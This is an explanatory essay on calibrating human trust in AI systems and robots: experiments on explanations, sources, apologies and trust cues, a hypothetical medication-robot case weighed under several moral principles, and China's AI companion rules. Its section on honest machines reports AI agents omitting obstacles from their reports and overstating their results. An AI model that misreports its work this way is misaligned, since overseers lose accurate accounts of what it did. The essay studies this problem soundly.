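An explanation could reduce over-reliance by revealing bad reasoning, and a source could do so by letting people check a claim elsewhere. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested both on 308 people, who answered hard yes-or-no and either-or questions with help from a fictitious model. Half of the model's answers were wrong. The first two columns of figures below come from the experiment. The last two are calculations of how often people would answer correctly if the model were right 50% or 90% of the time and they treated its answers as they did in the experiment.

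| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | People's accuracy if the model is right 50% of the time | People's accuracy if it is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% | 63% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 72% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% | 69% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 52% | 74% |

When people saw only an answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Adding sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

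Even so, on these figures, sources alone are the best choice only if the model is right less than about 57% of the time. Above that, adding an explanation helps, because there are fewer wrong answers to catch and more right ones to accept. A designer who tested both formats on a model that was wrong half the time would choose sources alone, which would be the wrong choice for a model that is usually right, unless accepting a wrong answer did much more harm than rejecting a right one.

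Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for those who had sources but did not open them. Some of this difference may be because careful people are more likely to open sources. The sources were real and mostly accurate, whereas some chatbots have cited sources that do not exist or do not support their claims.

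People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself, but they still accepted 70% of such answers, compared with 83% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. One contradictory answer included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight such contradictions. This seems promising, though only three of the answers in the experiment contained one.

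Explanations may work better when they make an answer easy to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone. A reader can check each step of an explained sum, but an explanation of an obscure fact often just adds more facts to check.

Experts can misjudge sources too. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer questions about skin conditions. An AI system called CORA then gave them an answer with citations. The physicians judged whether each citation supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%.

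When CORA was wrong and physicians had been right, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. When CORA was right and physicians had been wrong, they corrected their answer in 93 of 121 cases if they thought a citation supported CORA, compared with 17 of 50 if they thought none did.

Chanda and colleagues treat the first result as a safety risk, but their counts suggest that under-reliance was the bigger problem. The physicians failed to correct a wrong answer in 61 cases where CORA was right, and gave up a right answer in 17 cases where it was wrong. CORA was right in about 87.5% of the 736 cases, so the physicians would have done better on average by following it every time.

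The trial does not show that the citations caused any of this. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its citations more generously, and no group saw the answers without citations. A better test would be to add good, irrelevant or misleading citations at random to the same answers.

### Making people think first

*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people over-rely less on an AI if they have to decide before they see its recommendation. Deciding first gives them an answer of their own to compare with the AI's. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites studies in which prompts to deliberate also reduced over-reliance, and one in which questions designed to make people reason about a chatbot's answers helped them spot flawed claims.

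Advice that hints at an answer without stating it works in a similar way, because the user has to take the last step. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, such hints helped people keep their own answer when it was better than the advice, but also made them significantly slower. Even a ten-second pause before each of 100 decisions adds up to about 17 minutes.

According to *Is That Clear?*, people also tend to give lower ratings to designs that make them think, even when those designs reduce over-reliance. A company that chooses features by how much its users like them would therefore tend to drop such designs even when they work.

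Thinking first is most useful to people who have some chance of finding the answer. For someone who knows very little about a subject, thinking first may only give her a wrong answer to defend. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' trial all answered before they saw CORA's advice, and perhaps some of them rejected good advice because they had already committed to an answer. But no group saw the advice straight away, so we can't tell from the trial whether this happened.

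### Cues that respond to the user's trust

A machine that always argues for its answers will encourage people who already trust it too much, and one that always raises doubts will put off people who trust it too little. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) therefore had the AI argue for its answers when the user's trust was low and raise doubts when it was high. They did not try to detect over-reliance itself, because the AI would have to know that the answer the user was accepting was wrong, and it could then correct the answer.

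People with university degrees answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed fictitious patients. Participants answered each of 30 problems twice, first alone and then after seeing the AI's answer and stated confidence. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. If the rating was below 5, the AI's next answer came with an explanation supporting it; if the rating was above 8, it came with a counter-explanation giving reasons it might be wrong.

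When the doctors initially disagreed with the AI, their trust in it made a large difference to their decisions. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

The cues helped with both problems. Across the tasks, explanations reduced the rejection of right answers by 13% to 31% when trust was low, and counter-explanations reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by 10% to 23% when trust was high. People's final decisions also became more accurate, so the cues didn't just change how often people followed the AI. Showing the same explanations every time worked less well and made the doctors' decisions less accurate.

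A ten-second pause before the final decision also reduced over-reliance when trust was high. When trust was low, Srinivasan and Thomason showed the message "AI is thinking..." for ten seconds, which made little difference. The AI did no extra reasoning, so the message was untrue and would have been objectionable even if it had worked.

These are some of the best results for any remedy, but they come from small groups of 20 or 30 people. The main comparisons also cover only moments when trust was low or high, and the cues may have changed which people were included. For example, if explanations restored the trust of the most persuadable people, the low-trust comparison would include only the more stubborn ones.

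The method also needs a practical way to measure trust. Zhu and colleagues recommend tracking it through people's behaviour, but Srinivasan and Thomason tried several ways of doing this and none was accurate enough. Asking people to rate their trust after every answer would soon annoy them.

Whether high trust is over-trust depends on how reliable the machine is. The simulated AI was right 64% or 71% of the time, depending on the version, so a trust rating above 8 was probably too high. The same rating might suit an AI that was right 95% of the time, and counter-explanations could then lead people to reject correct answers. Designers would have to base the cut-off points on the machine's measured reliability and update them whenever that changed. A company could also misuse the method by showing only the explanations that raise trust whenever a customer began to have justified doubts.

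### Do apologies restore deserved trust?

After a robot makes a mistake, an apology can restore some of the trust it has lost. Whether the robot deserves that trust depends on what the mistake and the apology reveal about its future performance. Someone who already knows that a robot fails one delivery in four learns little from one more failure. If she overreacts, an apology may bring her trust closer to the robot's actual reliability. But someone who thought the robot never failed should trust it less after a failure, and an apology could stop her from doing so.

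*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people played hospital workers who could send a robot to deliver medicine or steer it themselves. After a failure, the robot gave one of four kinds of message. The researchers used the choices of 16 people over 60 rounds to estimate how each kind affected trust, which their model treated as either high or low.

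| Message after a failure | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | 88% | 0% |
| Short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% |

Denial best preserved people's trust, and a long explanation best restored it. These estimates are rough because the study had only 16 participants. More importantly, the robots succeeded 75% of the time whatever they said, so the messages changed people's trust without changing the robots' reliability. In one long explanation, a robot said that a staff member had cleaned a camera lens and that the mistake would not happen again, but the next robot was just as likely to fail.

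Trusting the robot lowered people's scores on average. A successful delivery by the robot earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering the robot by hand always earned 30. Sending the robot alone earned an average of 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points, 17.5 fewer than steering it. The robot would have had to succeed about 87% of the time to match the score from steering. Some people may have accepted a lower score to save themselves the effort of steering. But for anyone following the instructions to score as many points as possible, the messages that best preserved trust did the most harm.

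Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denials that deceive people or shift the blame from a robot that was at fault. They would accept a truthful denial, such as when a delivery failed because nobody was there to receive it. The same standard should apply to apologies, since "I'll make sure it doesn't happen again" is misleading if nobody has fixed the fault.

Admitting a failure can be useful even if the robot has not improved, because it prompts people to look for a mistake. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, had 54 people solve shape puzzles with a robot that was set up to fail in three of the six rounds. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or closed its gripper on nothing and carried on as if it held a piece. It then ignored the failure, said vaguely that something might have gone wrong and apologised, or said exactly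 what had happened and apologised. Except after a freeze, the exact apology also came with a correction.

When the robot had misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up, people trusted it more if it admitted the problem than if it ignored it. Admitting that it had frozen made no significant difference, perhaps because people had taken the pause for ordinary processing. A robot that corrects its own mistakes is more reliable, so it deserves some extra trust. But the vague apology raised trust about as much as the exact apology with a correction, and the difference between them was not significant.

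The vague apology deserved some credit because the robot used it to ask people to make any needed repairs. But the questionnaire covered whether the robot was reliable, consistent, competent and skilled, and a robot that cannot identify its own mistake has shown little skill. With so few participants, the study could also have missed a moderate difference between the two apologies.

Tabatabaei and colleagues also tested whether people are more forgiving of a robot that keeps making the same mistake. Such a result would fit Zhu and colleagues' advice to put consistency before accuracy. Eighteen people saw the same failure three times and 36 saw three different ones. Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest in their abstract that trust fell less when the failure was repeated, but the difference was not significant. People did rate the robot with varied failures as less intelligent after the second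 failure, though not after the third. Three failures may be too few for people to learn to work around a consistent fault.

A robot's expression can also help to restore trust. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot on tasks like those on a building site. When the robot failed, it displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. In a delivery task, people regained 44% of the trust they had lost, and in an information-gathering task they regained 38%. Most of the recovery was in how they rated the robot's interaction and communication, while their belief in its competence recovered only partly. This is roughly right, because an apology shows that a robot can report a failure but not that it has become better at its job. The sad face is harder to justify, since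 it suggests a regret that the robot presumably does not feel.

People do not accept apologies indefinitely. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study in which a robot that promised to do better and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) cites another in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored a robot's perceived trustworthiness after three failures. Repeated failures may therefore eventually correct undeserved trust, but a single failure can cause harm if the robot is delivering medicine.

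Researchers could test whether apologies restore deserved trust by repairing only some of the robots. All the robots would apologise, but half would then improve from 75% to 95% reliability while the rest would stay at 75%. With a good message, people would know which kind of robot they had, for example because it stated whether anyone had found and fixed the fault, and their trust in the repaired robots should recover more from the next delivery onwards. If trust recovered equally for both kinds, the apology would only be making people feel better about the robot.

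### Why the remedies depend on honest machines

Many of these remedies rely on the machine to describe itself accurately. A statement of confidence helps only if the machine is right about as often as it suggests, and reporting failures helps only if the machine reports most of them. Honesty in this sense means that the machine's reports about its work match what happened, and it does not require good intentions. People can check it by comparing the reports with the results.

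Companies may train models to sound surer than they should. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this happens because developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people prefer long, detailed explanations. They also suggest that once a model has produced an answer, it tends to continue with text that supports it. The explanation doesn't necessarily describe how the model reached its answer. However, many of the 16 people Kim and colleagues interviewed in a preliminary study thought that ChatGPT's explanations did so at least to some extent.

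The problem is more serious now that people give AI agents long tasks and read only a report at the end. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests its new models failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file, more often than an earlier model. Epoch AI, a research group, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. According to *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), one achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%, and the models' write-ups overstated the results.

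Omissions like these can make a machine seem better when it has become less honest. Suppose an agent fails at ten of every 100 tasks and reports eight of the failures. Of the 92 tasks that look successful, about 2% are really failures. If a new version also fails at ten tasks but reports only four failures, 96 tasks look successful and about 6% of them are really failures. A user who counts the reported failures will think the agent has improved and may check its work less, although she should check it more.

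OpenAI says that instructions it added to its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduced omissions from its reports. Some other remedies depend less on the machine's honesty. A pause gives people time to think, regardless of what the machine reports, and a link to a real source lets them check a claim. The software that runs an agent can automatically record missing files and failed tests and display this record next to the agent's report. Users could then see what the agent had left out, and the developer could count the omissions and publish the rate along with the agent's other errors.

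## Which moral principle should decide hard cases?

Even a machine that reports its work honestly can win more trust than it deserves if its designers give it a manner that people find hard to refuse. The extra trust sometimes benefits people, and designers have to decide whether the benefit justifies the means. Philosophers and engineers have proposed several principles for such decisions: prevention of harm, non-deception, respect for autonomy, care, loyalty to the user and accountability. Under all six, it is wrong for a companion robot to secretly sell recordings of its owner's conversations. The principles lead to different conclusions about machines that mislead people for their own good.

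### An invented case: the friendly medication robot

This case and its figures are imaginary. A robot tells a patient at home which medicines to take and when, and 95 of every 100 instructions are right. When the robot is plain, she follows 70% of the right instructions and 30% of the wrong ones. Its maker then gives it a friendly persona that asks about her grandchildren and says it worries when she misses a dose. She now follows 90% of the right instructions and 80% of the wrong ones.

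| | Plain robot | Friendly robot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right instructions followed (of 95) | 66.5 | 85.5 | 19 more |
| Wrong instructions followed (of 5) | 1.5 | 4 | 2.5 more |

If following a right instruction always leads to a good outcome and following a wrong one always leads to a bad outcome, the persona's net benefit is 19 − 2.5*k*, where a bad outcome matters *k* times as much as a good one. The net benefit is positive only when *k* is less than 7.6. For a mild painkiller, *k* might be 2, and the net benefit would equal 14 extra good outcomes. For a blood thinner, where an extra dose could cause dangerous bleeding, *k* might be 50, and the persona would do far more harm than good.

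The case probably exaggerates what a persona can do, because a friendlier manner barely changed people's trust in the larger experiments. It also assumes that friendliness doesn't make the robot less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues found that error rates in warm language models rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. If the persona raised the robot's error rate by the same amount, it would add only about 12.3 good outcomes and 8.4 bad ones, and the limit on *k* would fall from 7.6 to about 1.5.

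### Prevention of harm

Someone who judges designs only by their effects on people's welfare will accept this calculation and use the persona whenever *k* is below 7.6. The best argument for this is that missed doses can also kill people. If a designer rejects the persona because it is manipulative, the patient will miss 19 more doses that she needs.

*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues that a properly programmed machine may eventually have a single duty, to "satisfice" expected welfare, which means achieving enough of it, not necessarily the most possible. If *k* is 5, the plain robot scores 66.5 − 7.5 = 59 and the friendly one scores 85.5 − 20 = 65.5. If 55 is enough, both robots do their duty, so this principle would permit the friendly persona but not require it.

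Comparing only two robots also leaves out better designs. A third robot might be plain but show the patient her prescription and explain what each pill is for. If she followed 85% of its right instructions and still only 30% of the wrong ones, the friendly robot would produce just 4.75 more good outcomes than this one, and 2.5 more bad ones. The persona would then be worth having only if *k* was below 1.9.

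The sum may also leave out other harms. For example, the patient's daughter might visit less often because her mother seems to have company, and a count of doses would not include that.

### Is the persona a deception?

The best-known rule against deceptive robots comes from a meeting that two British research councils held in 2010. People usually name the results after one of them, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) sets out five rules. The fourth is that robots should not be designed "in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users" and that their machine nature should be transparent.

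The rule is milder than it sounds, because Boden and colleagues think it is sometimes desirable for a robot to give the impression of real intelligence, as long as anyone who deals with it can "lift the curtain" and find out what it is. They were worried about companies that wait until people are attached to a robot toy and then claim it has needs that cost money to meet. Their version for the general public forbids only using illusory emotions to exploit vulnerable users. The medication robot might comply with that version, because its persona is meant to help, but break the fuller one if the patient can't find out that its worry is an act. Boden and colleagues found this rule the hardest to phrase, and Collins (2017), in *Vulnerable users*, questions whether it is correct about the nature of robots.

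A stricter principle forbids all deception, whatever good it does. In Technology and Society, the roboticist Ronald Arkin contrasts Kant's view that lying is fundamentally wrong with the argument that a robot's lie could sometimes save a life, for example by calming someone who panics during a rescue. On the Kantian view, the robot should not tell the patient that it worries, even if *k* is close to zero, but it may still ask about her grandchildren. The company could test the persona without the false claim, and if patients followed as many correct instructions, the lie would be unnecessary.

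In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher doubts that a claim like "I worry about you" is usually a lie. He distinguishes three kinds of robot deception. In external state deception, the robot misleads people about the world, for example by exaggerating an illness to sell them treatment. In superficial state deception, it seems to have a feeling or ability that it lacks. In hidden state deception, it conceals one that it has, as when it turns its eyes away while a hidden camera keeps recording.

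Danaher thinks superficial state deception is mostly not deception. We can't look inside other people, so we judge their feelings by their behaviour, and he thinks we should judge robots the same way. If a robot behaves completely and consistently as if it cares, we are entitled to treat its care as genuine. The medication robot would be deceptive only if its other behaviour didn't fit, for example if it lost interest in the patient whenever she had no pills to take.

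This argument leaves out some of the evidence. Danaher argues that a robot's lack of a brain or a biological body should not count against its displays of feeling. But we also know why the medication robot says it worries. A company expected this to make patients take more pills. That explains the robot's behaviour, however consistent, even if it feels no worry. Danaher does recommend asking whose motives a robot's signals really serve, and in this case they serve the company's.

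Others argue that the robot deceives people only if its makers meant it to. Amanda and Noel Sharkey, who study the ethics of care robots, reply that people can be deceived without anyone intending it. Some people with dementia believe that a toy doll is a real baby and give up their beds for it, although its makers designed it for children. Similarly, a patient who believes that her robot loves her is deceived even if its makers never intended her to believe it.

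The Sharkeys are right about the patient, since her belief is false whatever the company intended. Intention matters more to how much we should blame the company, though a company that could have foreseen the belief has a poor excuse. But the Sharkeys object to deception only when it harms people or society, for instance by leading families to replace human company with a robot. So on their account, somebody still has to weigh the persona's effects to decide whether its deception is wrong.

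*How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena* (Coeckelbergh, 2017) compares the illusions that machines create to stage magic. The comparison fits a patient who jokes with her daughter about the robot's worrying, because she knows the worrying is an illusion and enjoys it. It fits less well if the illusion affects which pills she takes, because a magic show rarely influences its audience's medical decisions.

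### What people think of robot deception

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) tested Danaher's three kinds of robot deception on 498 people, each of whom read one of three stories. In one, a home robot tells Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's, that her husband will be home soon, although he died about three years earlier. In another, a cleaning robot in a holiday home secretly films a guest. In the third, a robot shop worker complains that carrying a couch will leave it sore, although it has no feelings.

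| Story | Kind of deception | Average approval (−100 to 100) | Average deceptiveness (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie to Maria | External state | 23 | 62 |
| Secret filming | Hidden state | −75 | 78 |
| False soreness | Superficial state | −39 | 60 |

On average, people approved of the lie to Maria and disapproved of the false soreness, though they found the two about equally deceptive. So they were not judging these robots by deceptiveness alone. Many justified the lie by saying that it prevented harm or spared Maria's feelings. Of the 166 people who read about the false soreness, 92 called it deceptive. This suggests that Danaher's view is not the common one, although he is arguing about what people *should* think.

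Each kind of deception appeared in only one story, so the results may reflect the robots' purposes more than the kinds of deception. The lie spared a widow's feelings, while the faked soreness led a worker to find someone else to lift the couch. People might judge a robot less harshly if it faked worry to get a patient to take her medicine.

### Respect for autonomy

People are entitled to make their own decisions about their lives, including bad ones, so a patient may refuse treatment that would help her. Under this principle, a robot may not force her or influence her in ways that bypass her judgement. The friendly persona seems to do the latter, judging by the figures above. The patient follows right instructions 40 percentage points more often than wrong ones with the plain robot, but only ten points more often with the friendly one, so she is using her own judgement much less with the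 friendly robot.

A defender of the persona can reply that she may want the help. If she means to take her pills but keeps putting it off, a robot that gets her to take them is helping her carry out her own decision. No one can tell from the number of doses she takes whether the robot is helping or manipulating her, so someone has to ask her.

Michael and Susan Anderson, a computer scientist and a philosopher, have programmed a small humanoid robot to respect a patient's refusals to some extent. In Scientific American, they write that an ethical principle determines how often the robot reminds her to take a medicine. According to AZoRobotics, the robot balances the risk of a missed dose against her autonomy, and accepts her refusal of a painkiller, for example. When more is at stake, it can remind her again or tell a doctor. The Andersons count a repeated reminder as a minor intrusion and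 rule out force. Their principle limits how hard a robot may press a patient, but a charming robot could put considerable pressure on her with a single reminder.

*Ethics and Trust* (Fisher, List and colleagues, 2019) summarises a talk in which Andreas Matthias set a more demanding standard. He argued that a user can trust a robot's values only if they match her own, so that the robot can treat her as an "end" in Kant's sense, someone whose own aims matter. He doubted that the technology industry could achieve this under its present economic structure. A robot certified as safe could still fail this test by treating her reluctance as an obstacle.

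### Care

Care ethics starts from the relationship between the person who needs care and those who provide it. The philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe has turned it into a method for designing robots, based on four stages of care that the political theorist Joan Tronto described. The stages, each with its own value, are noticing a need (attentiveness), taking responsibility for it (responsibility), doing the work (competence), and finding out from the person whether the care has helped (reciprocity). Designers use these values to judge how a robot would affect the patient's care.

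Applied to the medication robot, this approach raises a problem that the sum leaves out. The patient's refusal may be a warning that the pill makes her sick or that she has already taken it, and an attentive nurse would ask why she is refusing. A robot charming enough to overcome most refusals also removes most of these warnings. A designer who accepted this argument would have the robot ask for her reason and pass it to a nurse.

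Reciprocity counts against the persona more directly. Nyholm (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, reports van Wynsberghe's later argument that robots can't truly reciprocate, and that a relationship in which they appear to rests on deception. Even so, care ethics does not forbid every persona. Van Wynsberghe says the analysis starts with roles, relationships and responsibilities, and that designers must then weigh duties and consequences, though she offers no equation for doing so.

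That makes the approach more useful for finding problems than for settling them. *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* (2024) calls it arguably the most developed attempt to apply care ethics to assistive robots. But *From care practices to speculative vignettes* (2024) found no empirical study that had followed the method, so there is little evidence about whether using it leads to better robots.

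### Loyalty to the user

A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or a trustee, has a legal duty to act with loyalty and care toward the person they serve. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) apply this idea to AI systems whose operators have such duties. They take a system's loyalty to mean alignment with the best interests of the people it serves. A loyal company may therefore use the persona if it really is in the patient's interests, so a duty of loyalty can be compatible with adding up benefits and harms.

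But loyalty also depends on why the company chose the persona. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers owe fiduciary duties to long-term users of an AI assistant, because they design it to seem to act in users' interests and so invite users to rely on it. A developer can breach these duties without hurting anyone. Similarly, a trustee who invests a client's money in a business she profits from does wrong even if the investment succeeds, because nobody can rely on a judgement made under that conflict of interest.

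Suppose a drug company pays the robot's maker for every dose the patient takes. Under the principle of loyalty, the persona is then wrong even if *k* is only 1 and the patient gains a great deal. Lange would require the maker to eliminate the conflict of interest by refusing the payments. If it couldn't do that, it would have to keep the conflict from influencing its decisions, for example by letting a separate team with no stake in sales design the persona. If that failed too, it would have to stop the activity.

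Lange adds duties of care, good faith and candour. Under the duty of care, the maker has to look for harms that patients can't detect themselves. A maker that could find out how many wrong instructions patients follow, but doesn't, breaches this duty even if nobody is harmed. The duty of good faith applies to the maker's reasons for changing the robot later. Candour requires the maker to tell the patient what she needs to know to protect herself, which presumably includes the fact that five in every 100 instructions are wrong.

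Danaher reaches a similar conclusion from friendship, arguing that a company that sells a robot as a companion should accept the loyalty that companions owe each other. If the medication robot chatted kindly to the patient while secretly reporting her missed doses to an insurer, that would be a betrayal, and a greater good would excuse it less easily than it would ordinary spying. People who doubt that a robot can be a friend can still accept this conclusion, because Lange's argument relies only on the company's implied promise to act in the patient's interest.

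Critics of fiduciary duties for technology companies, notably Lina Khan and David Pozen, object that conflicts of interest are built into the companies' business, that the duties would be hard to enforce at such a scale, and that adopting them could forestall stronger regulation. Lange replies by limiting the proposal to long-term assistants and offering it as an addition to regulation. This answers the objection about regulation better than the one about conflicts of interest, because a company is unlikely to conclude on its own that it should give up income it depends on, even if that income conflicts with its users' interests.

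Loyalty also can't replace autonomy, since a person's best interests may differ from her wishes. The patient may prefer to skip a pill that makes her too drowsy to read, while a robot loyal to her health coaxes her into taking it.

### Accountability

Under the fifth EPSRC rule, it should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot. Boden and colleagues suggest a register like the one for cars, or a searchable online licence naming the robot's manufacturer and owner. The principle forbids a company from releasing a robot if nobody will take responsibility for its mistakes.

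Nyholm borrows an example from Yorick Wilks that resembles the medication robot. A company presents a care robot as able to look after an elderly person, the robot gives her bad advice about what to wear, and she falls ill. When her family complains, the company points to small print under which customers use the robot at their own risk, even though the robot's manner encouraged her to depend on it.

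Accountability alone doesn't decide whether to use the persona. If a company used it, caused 2.5 more bad outcomes and compensated every victim, nobody could accuse the company of evading responsibility. But a patient who was poisoned might still have preferred avoiding the harm to being compensated for it.

### If the patient consents, or has dementia

| Principle | Without consent | With informed consent | With dementia |
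|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention of harm | Accepts the persona if *k* is below 7.6 | Same rule, but the patient can help to set *k* | Same rule, but the figures change |
| Strict non-deception | Rejects it if she believes the robot worries | Accepts it, because she knows it is an act | Rejects it if she can't keep that in mind |
| Autonomy | Rejects it if it gets around her judgement | Accepts it while she can change her mind | Depends on her earlier wishes and present refusals |
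| Care | Depends on whether anyone notices why she refuses | Still depends on this | Requires a person to watch how she responds |
| Loyalty | Accepts the sum, unless the company's interests shaped the persona | Consent alone does not remove a conflict | Demands more of the company |
| Accountability | Requires someone to answer for errors | She does not take over the blame | Also requires someone to supervise |

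Consent matters most for non-deception and autonomy, but only if the patient knows what she is agreeing to. She needs to be told that the worry is an act and that she will probably follow more wrong instructions as well as more right ones. Once she knows, the persona may stop working. The company would have to measure its effects again, and if they had disappeared, it would know that they had depended on a false belief.

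A nurse with nothing to gain, rather than the friendly robot, should ask her whether to keep the persona. Benthall and Shekman point out that most people don't read the contracts they accept online, and that a system trained to achieve a goal can learn to present choices in ways that get uninformed consent. A robot that can persuade her to follow 80% of its wrong instructions could probably persuade her to keep the persona.

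The principles conflict most when the patient has dementia. Suppose a patient can no longer tell right instructions from wrong ones, and follows 40% of both kinds from the plain robot and 80% of both from the friendly one. The persona then adds 38 good outcomes and two bad ones, and does net good as long as *k* is below 19. So the sum can favour the persona most when the patient is least able to agree to it or see through it. But *k* may also be higher for her, because she might not tell anyone that she feels dizzy or is bleeding.

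Rosero and colleagues found approval for the lie to Maria, but someone could approve of that lie and still object to the medication robot's false worry. The lie comforts Maria about a death she can do nothing about, whereas the false worry gets a patient to swallow pills, some of them the wrong ones.

### Has anyone put the principles in order?

The most famous ranking of principles for robots is Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics, which put not harming people first, obeying them second and the robot's own survival third. Boden and colleagues reject these laws as a practical guide because a robot can't know all the ways people might come to harm, and rules should bind the people who make and use robots. They have five rules of their own, which they don't rank.

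Designers also disagree about how to resolve such conflicts, according to Kozlovski (2022), in *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design*. One method is to survey the people affected and avoid features that even a few of them strongly oppose. Another is to adopt an ethical theory, such as care ethics, from the start. A third is to reinterpret one of the values or invent a design that avoids the conflict. Kozlovski argues that all three run into trouble when values have no common measure. This may be true of honesty and health, because there may be no set number of good outcomes that offsets one lie.

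In that case two robots may be "on a par": neither is better, but they are not exactly equal. Suppose a designer can't choose between the plain robot and the friendly one, and then learns that the friendly one leads to one more good outcome than she thought. If the two had been exactly equal, the extra good outcome would make the friendly one better, so if she still can't choose, they were not equal. Kozlovski thinks designers can choose rationally between options on a par, but this doesn't determine which option they should prefer.

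None of these philosophers ranks all six principles, but a partial ordering seems defensible. Loyalty and accountability can come first because putting them first usually does the patient little harm. The company can refuse a drug maker's money and name someone to answer for mistakes without causing the patient to miss a dose. The exception is a robot that nobody could afford to build without income that creates a conflict of interest. In that case, the company would at least have to show that patients would be worse off without the robot.

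The company should then look for a design that avoids the conflict between honesty and health, such as the robot that explains each pill. It should also make the robot more accurate. If 99 of every 100 instructions were right, the persona would do net good for any *k* below 39.6. If a conflict remains and the patient can decide for herself, the choice should be hers, because she will take the pills and she knows how much she minds being fooled. If she can't, someone who knows her and gains nothing from the robot should decide, considering what she said when she was well and whether she seems distressed now. That person will still need to do the sum and also ask whether she would have wanted a machine to pretend to worry about her.

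## What laws and standards require

Lawmakers have mostly chosen two of these principles, non-deception and prevention of harm. European law requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. California and New York add duties towards users who may be suicidal. China goes further and forbids companies from making people emotionally dependent on a machine. None of these laws imposes a general duty of loyalty like the one Lange proposes.

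### China's rules on AI companions

On 10 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Anthropomorphic Interaction Services, which took effect on 15 July. The measures have 32 articles, according to a full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa (2026). They apply to services for the public in mainland China that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction, such as care, company or support. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, teaching and research are exempt unless they involve such interaction. A study assistant that becomes a student's confidant might therefore be covered.

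The Cyberspace Administration of China's draft (2025) lacked the word "continuing" and the list of exclusions. Singer and Sheehan (2026) warned in *China Is Worried About AI Companions* that the draft could burden the makers of chatbots as well as companions. The final text is narrower but still vague. The legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026) criticise its definitions and the way it sorts vulnerable users in *Precise Regulation of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services*, and suggest taking a user's mental state into account. For example, a lonely 40-year-old may need more protection than a sociable 70-year-old.

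Article 8 forbids companies to pander to users to the point that users become dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer. It also forbids psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their interests. Article 10 forbids services to have the goal of replacing people's social lives, controlling their minds or making them dependent. A company can easily deny having such a goal, so regulators would have to infer it from what the company rewards, such as hours spent chatting. Article 10 also requires companies to be able to warn of over-dependence and to guide users on emotional boundaries.

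Users also gain the right to copy and delete their conversations. Companies may not pass these conversations to third parties without the users' explicit consent, unless another law provides for it. When users ask to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not keep them talking. Companies must also answer complaints by a stated deadline and give notice before they close a service.

The agencies changed the draft in both directions:

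| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final measures, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minors | Emotional companionship allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives for any minor; consent needed for other services under age 14 |
| Older users | No imitation of their relatives or other specific people | Guidance and prominent warnings instead of a ban |
| A user who says she will kill herself | A human takes over the chat and contacts her guardian or emergency contact | The company steps in with help and contacts them |
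| Two hours of continuous use | Reminder to pause | Reminder to watch the time |
| Using chats to train models | Separate consent for all chats | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| Fines under the measures themselves | None | Up to 200,000 yuan |

The change for older users is relevant to the story of Maria, the woman with Alzheimer's whose robot tells her that her dead husband will be home soon. Under the draft, a company could not have sold her a companion that imitated her husband. The final measures allow this in principle, subject to the general rules on manipulation and dependence, and they encourage companionship for older people. The draft also banned false promises that seriously affect users' behaviour, which might have included a chatbot's promise always to be there. The final list of prohibited practices omits these promises, although the ban on manipulation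 might cover some.

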